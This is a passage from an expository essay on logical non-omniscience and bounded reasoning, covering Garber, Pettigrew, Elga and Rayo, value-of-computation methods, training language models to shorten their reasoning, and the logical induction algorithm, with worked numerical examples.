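When the agent calculates the digit, it answers a question it already had a credence about, and it can update in the ordinary way. Other discoveries concern how claims are connected, and Garber (1983) argued in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that science depends on discoveries of this kind.

Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that older theories couldn't explain. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new equations of gravity by showing that they accounted for the shift. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that this argument makes no sense on the standard model of an idealized agent, because Einstein was already certain of the shift, and updating on something you are already certain of doesn't change your other beliefs.

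Garber argued that Einstein learned a logical fact, that the equations entail the shift. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as they wrote the equations down, so they could not have gained confidence by discovering it later. The standard model therefore fails to describe some of the ways people learn even about the physical world.

Garber compared two ways of describing the discovery. In the first, which he called the evolving probability model, the agent sets its credence in the evidence, given the theory, to 1, and then adjusts its other credences until they fit together. They can fit together in many ways, so its credence in the theory might rise, fall or stay the same. The model doesn't help in Einstein's case. He was already certain of the shift, so his credence in it given the equations was 1 before he did the derivation.

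Garber preferred to give the agent a credence in the sentence "the theory entails the evidence" and let it update on that sentence like any other. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.5 that the equations entail the shift. The physicist's credence in the equations would be 0.5 given that they entail it and 0.1 given that they don't, so it is 0.3 overall. Completing the derivation raises it to 0.5, although the astronomical evidence hasn't changed.

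To make room for such a credence, Garber gave up the idea of one probability function over everything science might ever discuss. He wanted something more like a pocket calculator than a scientific robot, with a small language set up for the problem at hand. In that language, "*A* entails *B*" is a single unit with no internal structure. The agent needs to know only one thing about it, that if *A* is true and *A* entails *B*, then *B* is true as well:

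*P*(*A* and *B* and "*A* entails *B*") = *P*(*A* and "*A* entails *B*").

Garber proved that an agent can satisfy this condition and the laws of probability while being unsure of nearly every statement that *A* entails *B*. The only exceptions are those in which *A* is a tautology and *B* is a contradiction, which must have credence 0.

Garber's agent is still omniscient about part of logic. It must be certain of every tautology built from basic units with "and", "or" and "not", however long. Skipper and Bjerring complain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that some proposals merely replace logical omniscience with a different logical idealization, and Garber's seems to be one of them. Haim Gaifman (2004) further limited what the agent must keep track of. In his approach, credences cover only a restricted set of sentences and must respect only the deductions that the agent can carry out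 within that set.

Pettigrew argues that logical learning can't always consist of updating on a sentence. When the agent realizes that *C* means "*A* or *B*", it may have had no credence in any sentence stating this. It just rules out the worlds that don't fit. Under Pettigrew's more general rule for such cases, the agent assigns its worlds weights that reproduce its credences, removes the worlds it has ruled out, and scales up the remaining weights.

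For example, suppose the agent knows what *C* means and has credences of 1/4 in *A*, 2/3 in *B* and 3/4 in *C*. These credences fix the weights at 2/12 for the world where *A* and *B* are both true, 1/12 for *A* alone, 6/12 for *B* alone and 3/12 for neither. If a truth table then shows that *A* and *B* are not both true, the agent removes the world where they are and multiplies the other weights by 12/10. Its credences become 1/10 in *A*, 6/10 in *B* and 7/10 in *C*.

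### When is it irrational not to think?

Pettigrew, following a suggestion of Hacking's, uses Good's theorem to answer the worry that Personal Probabilism rewards laziness, since an agent that never reasons never rules out any worlds by reasoning. By the theorem, an agent should work out a logical fact whenever the expected improvement in its later decisions is greater than the cost of the work. In the digit bet, the improvement is 50 units and the cost is 5, so an agent that guesses makes a mistake even though its credences were fine.

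Whether it is irrational to doubt a logical truth therefore depends on the person. Pettigrew has taught logic for years and would be irrational to doubt a textbook law that he could check in seconds. A student who learned about truth tables this morning might reasonably be unsure of the same law, since checking it would take them much longer. This view doesn't require a general line between obvious and subtle truths of logic.

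The argument also explains why some agents must still be logically omniscient. Pettigrew concludes that an agent must acquire all logical knowledge if it has unlimited computation and storage and its reasoning takes no time or other resources. Such an agent needn't know every empirical fact, because gathering evidence can take time and effort even when reasoning doesn't. For example, it might have to walk round the Library of Congress to count the books.

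Much of this conclusion depends on valuing accuracy for its own sake. When applied to practical utility, Good's theorem requires an agent to learn something for free only if the result might change a decision. An agent that cares only about a bet on one digit would have to learn that digit, but would have no practical reason to learn the next one. Pettigrew covers such cases with a version of the theorem about accuracy, in which learning is worthwhile whenever it might change a credence.

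### Obvious steps and divided minds

Even someone who hasn't thought about the matter shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But requiring agents to respect every obvious logical connection like this one would require them to respect the less obvious ones too, and so to be logically omniscient. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, points out that simple steps are enough to reach every consequence in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some".

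Elga and Rayo (2021) give a short proof in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Suppose *A*₁ obviously entails *A*₂, *A*₂ obviously entails *A*₃, and so on up to *A*ₙ. An agent that respects each step has at least as much credence in each sentence as in the one before. Its credence in *A*ₙ is therefore at least as high as its credence in *A*₁, even if the connection between them is far from obvious and takes a thousand steps to establish.

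Pettigrew can avoid this objection by treating each step as an action the agent has to take. One step takes almost no effort, so skipping it is usually irrational, but a billion steps may take more effort than the answer is worth. Dogramaci also objects that rules like Pettigrew's may require nothing of anybody, because for any claim, there could be somebody who hasn't ruled out that it's false. Pettigrew replies that this doesn't exempt any particular person from the rule. A logic teacher who has derived a formula many times must be certain of it, even if other people haven't ruled out that it's false.

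Elga and Rayo imagine that Professor Moriarty has given Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left the solution on a note nearby. Watson should obviously look at the note, but in the standard model he is already certain of the solution, so looking would only waste effort.

Elga and Rayo give one person several sets of credences, each of which applies in different circumstances. Consider two people trying to complete an English word that has four blanks followed by MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt" and could use it in an essay, but only one of them thinks of it. Elga and Rayo would describe the person who doesn't with a table. One row, for when "dreamt" has come to mind, has a high credence that it is an English word with that spelling. Another row, for when it hasn't, has a low one. The credences within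 each row obey the laws of probability, and the person should maximize expected utility according to the row that applies.

In this theory, thinking moves a person from one row to another by shifting their attention, which makes a new batch of obvious information available. Expected utility can guide the choice of what to attend to next. Suppose finishing the crossword is worth 10 units to the solver, who has a credence of 0.3 that running through irregular past tenses will bring the word to mind. If the effort has a disutility of 1 unit and the solver has no other hope of finishing, trying is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 units. A perfectly coherent agent has only one row, so it gains nothing by thinking. Choosing well among many possible lines of thought is harder, and AI researchers have studied this problem as the value of computation.

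But every row is coherent across *logically possible* worlds, and the digit of pi has the same parity in all of them, so no row can contain a credence of 0.5 that the digit is even. A defender of the theory can say that the uncertainty is really about words. Schwarz gives the example of someone who knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but not that "warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" expresses the same fact. Likewise, a person might in a sense know every mathematical truth and still be unsure whether the sentence "the digit is even" expresses one.

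Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that this combination of divided minds and ignorance about words fails, and that this affects Elga and Rayo's theory. They grant that some ignorance of logic is ignorance about words, and that minds can be divided in any way short of the most extreme. In the digit bet, for example, someone who understands "pi", "digit" and "even", and knows how the meanings of words combine, has information that fixes whether the sentence is true. If all that information is in one row, the credences in that row must already give the right answer.

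A defender could reply that the information is scattered over many rows, and that a person can act only on the row that applies at the time. This is plausible for the forgotten word, but much less so for a digit of pi that takes billions of steps to calculate, because a person can have the whole definition of pi clearly in mind and still have no idea what the digit is. Hacking's approach handles the digit more directly, but it has to accept worlds in which mathematics is different.

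### A bookmaker who has done the calculation

Hacking's approach protects the agent from a bookmaker who knows no more than it does. But suppose the digit is even and the bookmaker has calculated it. The agent's credence that the digit is odd is 0.5, so it will pay 49 units for a bet that pays 100 if the digit is odd. The agent is certain to lose the 49 units, and the bookmaker needed no evidence about the world to set up the bet.

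But a bookmaker who has seen the result of a horse race can do the same to anyone who hasn't, and nobody would call the victim irrational for being unsure who won. Unlike the result of the race, the digit is something the agent could have worked out, at least in principle. How much this difference matters depends on how much computation that would take.

At the agent's own credences, buying the bet has an expected value of 50 − 49 = 1 unit. If the agent calculates the digit first, it will buy the bet only if the digit is odd, so it can expect 0.5 × 51 = 25.5 units, minus the cost of calculating. If that cost is 5 units, the agent should calculate, and betting without calculating is a mistake. At a cost of 30 units, calculating would leave the agent 4.5 units worse off on average than not betting at all.

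If the agent can't do the calculation, the argument doesn't help it set its credences. It would be safe from this bookmaker only if it were certain of the right answer, and it can't tell which answer is right. Picking one and becoming certain of it would be worse than staying at 0.5, since an agent certain of "odd" would pay 99 units for the losing bet.

The agent can still protect itself in other ways. If it knows that the bookmaker owns a much bigger computer, the bookmaker's eagerness to sell bets on "odd" is evidence that the digit is even, so the agent should become less confident of "odd" and probably decline. It could also refuse to bet on mathematics with strangers.

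So the bookmaker's profit measures what the agent loses through ignorance when it bets against someone who has calculated more, but it does not prove that the agent's credences were irrational. Avoiding such losses can be a good reason to buy computing power, which gives some support to Omohundro's claim that competition pushes machines to reason better.

Repeated losses reflect worse on the agent. If the bookmaker sells it a losing bet on each of a thousand digits, always at 49 units, the agent loses 49,000. It could have noticed that this bookmaker's bets always lose without calculating a single digit. A reasonable standard might therefore require an agent to avoid endless losses to opponents with limited computing power, but allow it to lose to one that can calculate anything. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* discusses models in which the traders seeking a sure profit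 have limited computing resources. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) used a standard of this kind to design an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical statements and improves them over time.

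## How to put a value on a single computation

The digit bet has so far involved one calculation, which is certain to give the right answer. Usually an agent has many computations to choose from, and their results are less conclusive. A chess player can study any of several dozen moves to any depth, and most of that study only makes some moves look a little better or worse. To think well, a bounded agent needs some idea of how much each computation would help it at that moment.

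The standard approach treats computations as actions that use resources and have uncertain benefits. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) trace this approach to 1968, when Matheson adapted the theory of the value of information to analysis and computation, and I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control a chess program's search. Good also distinguished *Type I rationality*, which follows decision theory regardless of the resources reasoning uses, from *Type II rationality*, which takes those resources into account. Most of the formal work began about twenty years later.

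### Horvitz's expected value of computation

In 1987, while working on medical software, Horvitz split the value of a computation into two parts in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. The *object-related* part is the expected utility of the best action the agent can pick with the results it has. The *inference-related* part is the disutility of computing, such as the harm a patient suffers while a doctor waits for the program to finish.

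Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turned this into a formula for the *expected value of computation*, or EVC. Let *v* describe the result the agent has now and *r* the resources it has used. If it computes until it has used *r*′, it will have some new result *v*′, and *p*(*v*′ | *r*′) is its credence in each possibility. Let *u*ₒ be the object-related utility of a result and *u*ᵢ the inference-related cost. When the two parts simply add up,

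EVC(*r*′) = [Σ<sub>*v*′</sub> *p*(*v*′ | *r*′) × *u*ₒ(*v*′) − *u*ₒ(*v*)] − [*u*ᵢ(*r*′) − *u*ᵢ(*r*)].

The first bracket is the gross value of computing and the second is its cost. In the original digit bet, they are 50 and 5 for an undecided agent. For an idealized agent, the first bracket is always zero.

Horvitz and colleagues apply the formula to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing and she doesn't get a ventilator, her heart may stop. If her doctors put her on one needlessly, weaning her off it may take a long time, and she could die of pneumonia. A program has her symptoms and a network of 37 medical variables, which together determine the probability that her lungs are failing. Computing that probability exactly means solving 144 subproblems, which would take almost half an hour at about 12 seconds each on the computer the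 researchers used.

The program doesn't have to finish. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the final probability, and in a typical run the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose the ventilator is the better choice whenever the probability is above 0.3. Once the program has narrowed the range to 0.4 to 0.65, further calculation has no gross value, because it can't change the decision. In sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that the program could cross the threshold for a decision well before it had the final answer.

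When results improve smoothly, simple calculus gives the best time to stop. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a program whose result after *t* seconds is worth 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, where *k* is how fast it improves. If each second of delay costs *c*, the program should stop when another moment of thought would add exactly as much as it costs, which is at

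*t*\* = −ln(*c* / *k*) / *k*.

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the best time to stop is after 9.16 seconds. Doubling *c*, the penalty for delay, cuts this to 2.23 seconds. If *c* is as large as *k*, the program should act at once.

### Russell and Wefald's value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar measure for programs that search through possible moves in a game. Later researchers mostly use their term, the *value of computation*. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarizes the definition in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. Let α be the action that looks best now, *S* a computation, and α<sub>*S*</sub> the action that will look best after *S*. If *U* is the utility of an action, |*S*| the time that *S* takes, and *TC* the cost of that time, the value of the computation is

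*V*(*S*) = *U*(α<sub>*S*</sub>) − *U*(α) − *TC*(|*S*|).

The agent doesn't know these utilities or what result *S* will produce, so it has to use the expected value of *V*(*S*). It keeps running whichever computation has the highest expected value until no computation has a positive expected value, then takes the action that looks best.

Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives a formula for the gross value of studying a move that isn't the current favorite. Let *m* be the estimated value of the favorite, and *p*(*x*) the probability density that the other move's estimate will be *x* after the computation. Then

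gross value = ∫<sub>*m*</sub><sup>∞</sup> *p*(*x*) × (*x* − *m*) d*x*.

The integral starts at *m* because the computation helps only if the other move overtakes the favorite. Suppose the favorite is worth 50, and more study will put the other move at 70 with probability 0.25 or at 40 with probability 0.75. Studying the other move has a gross value of 0.25 × (70 − 50) = 5. If that move could reach at most 49, studying it would be worthless, even if the program had a very uncertain estimate of its value.

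This definition fits a computation that the agent acts on immediately. After most computations, the agent keeps thinking, so the value of *S* depends on what it computes afterward. To avoid predicting this, Russell and Wefald made the *single-step assumption*, which values each computation as if it were the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they showed that the assumption is untenable in general. They still used it in a program for the board game Othello, and the program soundly beat a standard search method called alpha-beta.

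Russell tested a refined version of the program against alpha-beta, with both programs scoring positions the same way. When alpha-beta searched six moves deep, Russell's program won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to say much about which program plays better, but a 60-fold difference in positions examined is too large to ignore. However, counting positions leaves out the time Russell's program spent deciding which ones to examine.

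### Thinking as a series of decisions

Hay and colleagues dropped the single-step assumption by treating a whole episode of thinking as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of making one choice after another under uncertainty. They call the result a *metalevel decision problem*, because the agent is choosing what to compute and not yet what to do in the world. It has four parts:

- The *states* record the results of all the computations so far. These results fix the agent's credences, so Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, describe a state simply as a belief, *b*. There is also a final state for when the agent has stopped thinking.
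- The *actions* are the computations *c* that the agent hasn't done yet, and stopping.
- The *transition probabilities* *P*(*b*′ | *b*, *c*) are the agent's credences about how each computation would change its beliefs.
- The *rewards* are −cost(*c*) for each computation and *U*(*b*) for stopping, where *U*(*b*) is the expected utility of the action that looks best given *b*.

Let *V*(*b*) be the most the agent can expect from state *b* onward. It can stop and get *U*(*b*), or do a computation and carry on from wherever that leads:

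*V*(*b*) = max { *U*(*b*), max<sub>*c*</sub> [ −cost(*c*) + Σ<sub>*b*′</sub> *P*(*b*′ | *b*, *c*) × *V*(*b*′) ] }.

The value of computation *c* in state *b* is then

VOC(*c*, *b*) = −cost(*c*) + Σ<sub>*b*′</sub> *P*(*b*′ | *b*, *c*) × *V*(*b*′) − *U*(*b*).

The sum contains *V*(*b*′), not *U*(*b*′), so a computation gets credit for any useful thinking that it leads to.

We can try this on a version of the digit bet with two computations. A rough check is right 80 percent of the time and costs 1 unit. The exact calculation is always right, but it now costs 25 units. The agent can do each once and starts with a credence of 0.5 that the digit is even.

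| Plan | Chance of a right answer | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Rough check, then answer | 0.8 | 1 | 79 |
| Exact calculation, then answer | 1 | 25 | 75 |
| Rough check, exact calculation, then answer | 1 | 26 | 74 |

We solve the problem by working backward. After the rough check, the agent has a credence of 0.8 in one of the answers, so answering is worth 80 units from then on. Doing the exact calculation first is worth 75, so the agent should answer. At the start, the rough check is worth 79 − 50 = 29 units and the exact calculation is worth 75 − 50 = 25, so the agent should run the check and then answer.

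The exact calculation is worth 25 units before the agent runs the check and −5 units afterward, although the calculation hasn't changed. If the calculation cost less than 21 units, the agent should skip the check and calculate straight away.

A computation's value also depends on the agent's other options. Hay and colleagues describe a choice among three actions. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. For 0.2 units each, the agent can find out exactly what the first or the second is worth. If the third action is worth 0, examining the first action first yields an expected 1.05 units, and examining the second first yields about 1.01. If the third is worth 1, the figures are about 1.14 and 1.20, so the agent should start with the second, and no fixed ranking of the two computations is right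 in both cases.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

Solving a metalevel decision problem exactly means considering every sequence of computations. An agent that follows the *myopic policy* avoids this by returning to the single-step assumption. It would do well in the example above, running the rough check and then stopping.

Now suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.9 that the digit is even, and it can run several rough checks whose errors are independent. If the first check returns "even", the agent becomes more confident. If it returns "odd", the credence in "even" falls to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and "even" is still the better answer. One check can't change the answer, so its value under the myopic policy is −1 unit, and the agent stops.

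Two checks can change the answer. The probability that both return "odd" is 0.1, the sum of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 for an even digit and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 for an odd one. The credence in "even" would then be 0.036 / 0.1 = 0.36, so switching to "odd" would be worth 64 units instead of 36, a gain of 28. Running both checks therefore has a gross value of 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 units.

The agent needs the second check only if the first returns "odd", which has a probability of 0.26. The average cost is 1 + 0.26 = 1.26 units, which leaves a net gain of 1.54. So the first check is worth running, but only because the agent may run another one after it.

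The loss from myopia can be much larger. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 and can run any number of independent checks. After one check, its credence in the likelier answer is 0.8. The next check can at worst bring it back to 0.5, so that check alone offers no expected gain, and the myopic policy stops with an expected value of 79 units. The best policy is to continue until one answer is three checks ahead. It takes about 4.8 checks on average, gives the right answer 98.5 percent of the time, and is worth about 93.6 units.

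These numbers depend on the checks being independent. Running the same program twice on the same input is normally no better than running it once, because it gives the same answer. To be useful, a second check has to be able to go wrong in a different way, perhaps because it uses different random numbers or another method.

Hay and colleagues proved that the myopic policy may stop computing too early but never too late. According to Callaway and colleagues, the myopic policy is optimal if each computation helps less than the one before. The two checks don't meet that condition, and neither did the calculation that was worthless until its fifth hour.

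They also proved that the expected number of computations under the best policy can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each check costs 1 unit and knowing the answer to a bet is worth 50, the best policy runs at most 50 checks on average.

This limits only the average. If the checks keep disagreeing, the agent's credence can repeatedly return to 0.5. Each time, the agent faces the same problem it started with and can't recover the value it has lost by checking, so it should keep checking. With enough bad luck, an agent that makes no mistakes can lose more value by checking than the decision was ever worth.

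### Deciding what to compute takes computation

We found the best plan for the two-computation bet by comparing four plans, which was also a computation. If the comparison had reduced the agent's payoff by 40 units, the agent would have ended up with 39 and should just have guessed. But to find out whether the comparison was worth making, the agent would have needed another calculation, which would also have reduced the payoff, and so on. Horvitz warned that an agent with no limit on such reasoning could face "infinite analytical regress".

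The metalevel decision problem doesn't remove this regress. *V*(*b*) is what an agent can expect if it chooses its computations perfectly and choosing them takes no computation. This amounts to assuming an idealized agent one level up, which is unsure of the digit but sees at once which computations are worth doing. The value of a computation is therefore well defined for a bounded agent, but the agent may be unable to work it out.

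Horvitz and Breese stop the regress by making the highest level take very little time. In their model, a program spends some time solving a problem, some time planning how to solve it, and a small fixed time deciding how to divide its effort. This last step is short because they derived the formulas it uses, such as the one for *t*\*, in advance. In their numerical example, applying the formula takes a hundredth of a second, and the computation it controls takes 9.16 seconds. The program doesn't calculate whether that hundredth of a second is worth spending, because its designers have already decided that it is.

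Few problems have such convenient formulas. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, imagine a newspaper company that plans delivery routes for three cities overnight. A program can improve any of the three plans, and the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4 units.

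Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing up the time is NP-complete even with perfect predictions like these. An efficient method for every case would therefore also provide one for a huge family of other problems that computer scientists consider hard. They also proved that choosing which of several actions to evaluate next is at least as hard, even if each evaluation has a single step. A third problem, choosing tests to find out which state the world is in, is harder still in general.

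These results concern the worst case. Dividing the time is easy if each extra hour helps less than the one before, and it may be manageable if there aren't too many hours to divide. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many algorithms have a setup phase that produces no improvement, so their returns don't diminish from the start.

### Shortcuts and learned rules

In practice, agents have to use methods that take less computation than solving the metalevel problem and work well enough most of the time. The simplest is a fixed rule. Horvitz suggests that a medical program could store advice for emergencies. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, a crude rule available immediately may do more good than a careful calculation that arrives too late. The program could work out such rules in its idle time, when delay does little harm.

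Hay and colleagues propose a *blinkered* policy, which looks any number of steps ahead but considers computations about only one action at a time. It would find the two-check plan. In simulated problems with 25 possible actions, it did significantly better than the myopic policy and several others.

Hay and colleagues also used the game of Go to compare a method based on the value of information with a widely used method called UCT. Both simulate many games to see which move tends to win. UCT chooses which moves to simulate with a rule designed for gamblers at slot machines, and Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model. Simulating a bad move takes only a little time, whereas a gambler loses money on every bad machine. The rule also doesn't determine when to stop simulating and make a move.

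Their program stopped simulating when an upper bound on the value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations available per move, it won 64 percent of games against UCT. The advantage was greatest for intermediate numbers of simulations. Stopping early led to bad moves when too few were available, and the saved simulations added little when there were very many.

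Callaway and colleagues trained a program to decide when to compute. Their method uses two numbers that are much easier to calculate than the value of computation: the gross value of a single computation followed by an immediate decision, which is usually an underestimate, and the value of perfect information, which is usually an overestimate. In the bet that starts at a credence of 0.9, these are 0 and 10 units, and the two-check plan's gross value of 2.8 lies between them. The method estimates the gross value as a weighted average of such numbers, subtracts a multiple of the cost, and adjusts the weights by trial and error.

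In their first experiment, the program had to predict which of two outcomes would happen, such as whether a stock would rise or fall. It gained 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. Before answering, it could draw up to 29 pieces of evidence, losing a fixed number of points for each. This problem is small enough to solve exactly, so Callaway and colleagues could compare the learned rule with the best possible one. They tried 500 settings of the weights, estimated how well each did from 2,500 practice rounds, and tested the resulting rule on 3,000 new rounds.

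The learned rule scored at most 5.19 percent below the best possible one, whatever the penalty for drawing evidence. It beat the myopic policy by 20.3 percent on average across the penalties at which it was best to draw more than one piece of evidence. A separate analysis of the exact values showed why. When the penalty was high, the value of a single further draw predicted the value of computation perfectly. When it was low, the value of perfect information mattered more, because a program that can make many draws has to consider what they could reveal together.

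However, the score doesn't include the computation used for learning, which took 1.25 million practice rounds for each rule. An agent that makes the same kind of decision millions of times can spread that computation over all of them, but an agent that faces one unusual decision can't learn this way.

### Training language models to think less

Language models can often answer a question better if they first write out their reasoning. A logic puzzle already contains all the information needed to solve it, so a model that does better on one this way is a practical example of gaining from computation alone. But each *token*, or piece of text, takes computation to produce, and a model may write a long argument for a question it could have answered at once. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used the value of computation to train models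 to avoid such unnecessary reasoning.

For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, they score a written chain of reasoning *z* as

score = log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ × log *l*(*z*).

Here π is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, with or without the reasoning, *l*(*z*) is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and γ is a constant, which the paper sets to 0.1. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8. With natural logarithms, the score is 1.39 − 0.46 = 0.93. If 200 tokens of reasoning raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.82, the score would be only 0.88.

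In each round of training, the model writes four chains of reasoning for every question. De Sabbata and colleagues keep the highest-scoring chain that leads to the right answer for each question, and train the model on the chains they kept. They compared this with STaR, a similar method that selects chains only for correctness, using three small models and questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

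The method shortened the reasoning by 20 to 27 percent compared with STaR, at about the same accuracy. Llama-3-8B, for example, averaged 96 tokens instead of 120, and its accuracy was 64.4 percent instead of 63.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

Unlike Russell and Wefald's measure, the score uses the correct answer to judge a finished piece of reasoning. An agent deciding whether to think has to estimate the benefit in advance. The trained model doesn't calculate that estimate. It has learned to write less, which avoids the regress as Horvitz's stored rules do, because the benefits and drawbacks were weighed beforehand.

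## How logical induction models beliefs that improve with computation

The formulas for the value of computation take an agent's credences as given. We could value a rough check at 29 units only because we assumed that the agent gave a credence of 0.5 to the digit being even and knew how reliable the check was. Hacking's approach doesn't supply these numbers, since it also permits a starting credence of 0.99. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard that rules out persistent errors of this kind and give an algorithm that meets it.

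"Logical Induction" weakens the standard set by the Dutch book argument. It requires only that a reasoner not lose an unlimited amount of money to any opponent with limited time to compute and limited money to risk.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction models a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market for mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth 1 unit if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so a reasoner with a credence of 0.7 in the sentence should consider 0.7 a fair price for a share. The reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at its prices. Each day it has more computing power and sets new prices, which reflect what it believes at the time rather than what it could work out.

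The model has three other parts:

- A *deductive process* slowly proves theorems and adds them to a list. On day *n*, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.
- A *trader* is a betting strategy. Each day it responds to the prices so far by buying or selling shares. It is *efficient* if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*<sup>10</sup>.
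- A *plausible world* is a way of labeling every sentence true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems on the list so far. These worlds provide a range of values for shares whose worth nobody has settled yet.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, judged by the worlds that are plausible on each day. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

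Suppose a reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 units by then. From that day on, the trader pays 0.5 for a share worth 1, so its profit grows without limit and the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that have no proof of their own. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 0.2 units each and ten in another at 0.3 units each, for 5 units in total. If the deductive process then proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least 10 units.

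### How the algorithm sets the prices

A market maker that knows a trader's strategy in advance can choose prices at which the trader has nothing to gain. The same method works for a mixture of traders. Suppose that at price *p*, one trader buys 0.8 − *p* shares in a sentence and another buys 0.5 − *p*, where a negative number means selling. If we give the first a weight of 1/2 and the second a weight of 1/4, together they buy

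0.5 × (0.8 − *p*) + 0.25 × (0.5 − *p*) = 0.525 − 0.75*p* shares.

This is zero at a price of 0.7, where the first trader's purchases match the second's sales. The mixture then gains nothing, whether or not the sentence is true.

When the market covers many sentences, a trader's demand for shares in one may depend on the prices of others. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the mixture would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because every trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the mixture buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, so it can't make a profit in any world.

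On day *n*, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list that eventually includes every efficient one. The list pairs programs with time limits, and a program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day.
2. It gives copies of each trader budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could push a copy's losses past its budget in a plausible world.
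3. It combines all the copies, giving the *k*-th trader with budget *b* a weight of 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>.
4. It searches for prices at which the combination gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> units that day in any world. These prices are its credences for the day.

Over all days, the combination can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which never exceeds 1 unit. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, a copy of it with a large enough budget could too. That copy has a fixed weight in the combination, and the other copies together can lose at most 2 units after weighting, so the combination's gains would be unlimited. This contradicts the 1-unit limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

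Traders must respond continuously to prices, which rules out a trader that buys whenever the price is below 0.5 and sells otherwise. Such a trader would profit at every price on the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5", because it would buy when the sentence is true and sell when it is false. When traders respond gradually, some price prevents this guaranteed profit, and a logical inductor's price for a series of such sentences approaches 0.5.

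The algorithm doesn't explain why a particular piece of reasoning should change a particular credence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that the algorithm's way of updating is "not very transparent".

### Learning a pattern before proving it

A logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges over time. If the credence, which acts as a market price, kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 0.2 per share each time. In the limit, the credences are also coherent, so every theorem has probability 1.

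A reasoner could easily achieve coherence about theorems alone by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and raising it to 1 when it found a proof. But it would learn nothing about a sentence before then, while a logical inductor can recognize a pattern long before it finds the proofs.

Suppose an efficient program writes out a list of theorems, one per day. The inductor's credence in the *n*-th theorem on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had made without proof. After enough of them proved correct, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

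*Logical Induction* also describes a hypothetical program that prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on an input would reveal the output, but each successive input takes far longer to run. The inductor comes to expect, by day *n*, that the output on the *n*-th input will be 0, 1 or 2. Its credences in the three outputs also come to add up to about 1, even while it can't tell which is right.

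### A series of remote digits

In this market's version of the digit bet, the agent bets on day *n* on whether digit number Ack(*n*, *n*) of pi is even, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. With the usual version of Ack, the bet on day 3 is about digit 61, and the bet on day 4 is about a digit whose position has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The sentence "digit number Ack(*n*, *n*) of pi is even" is still easy to write down.

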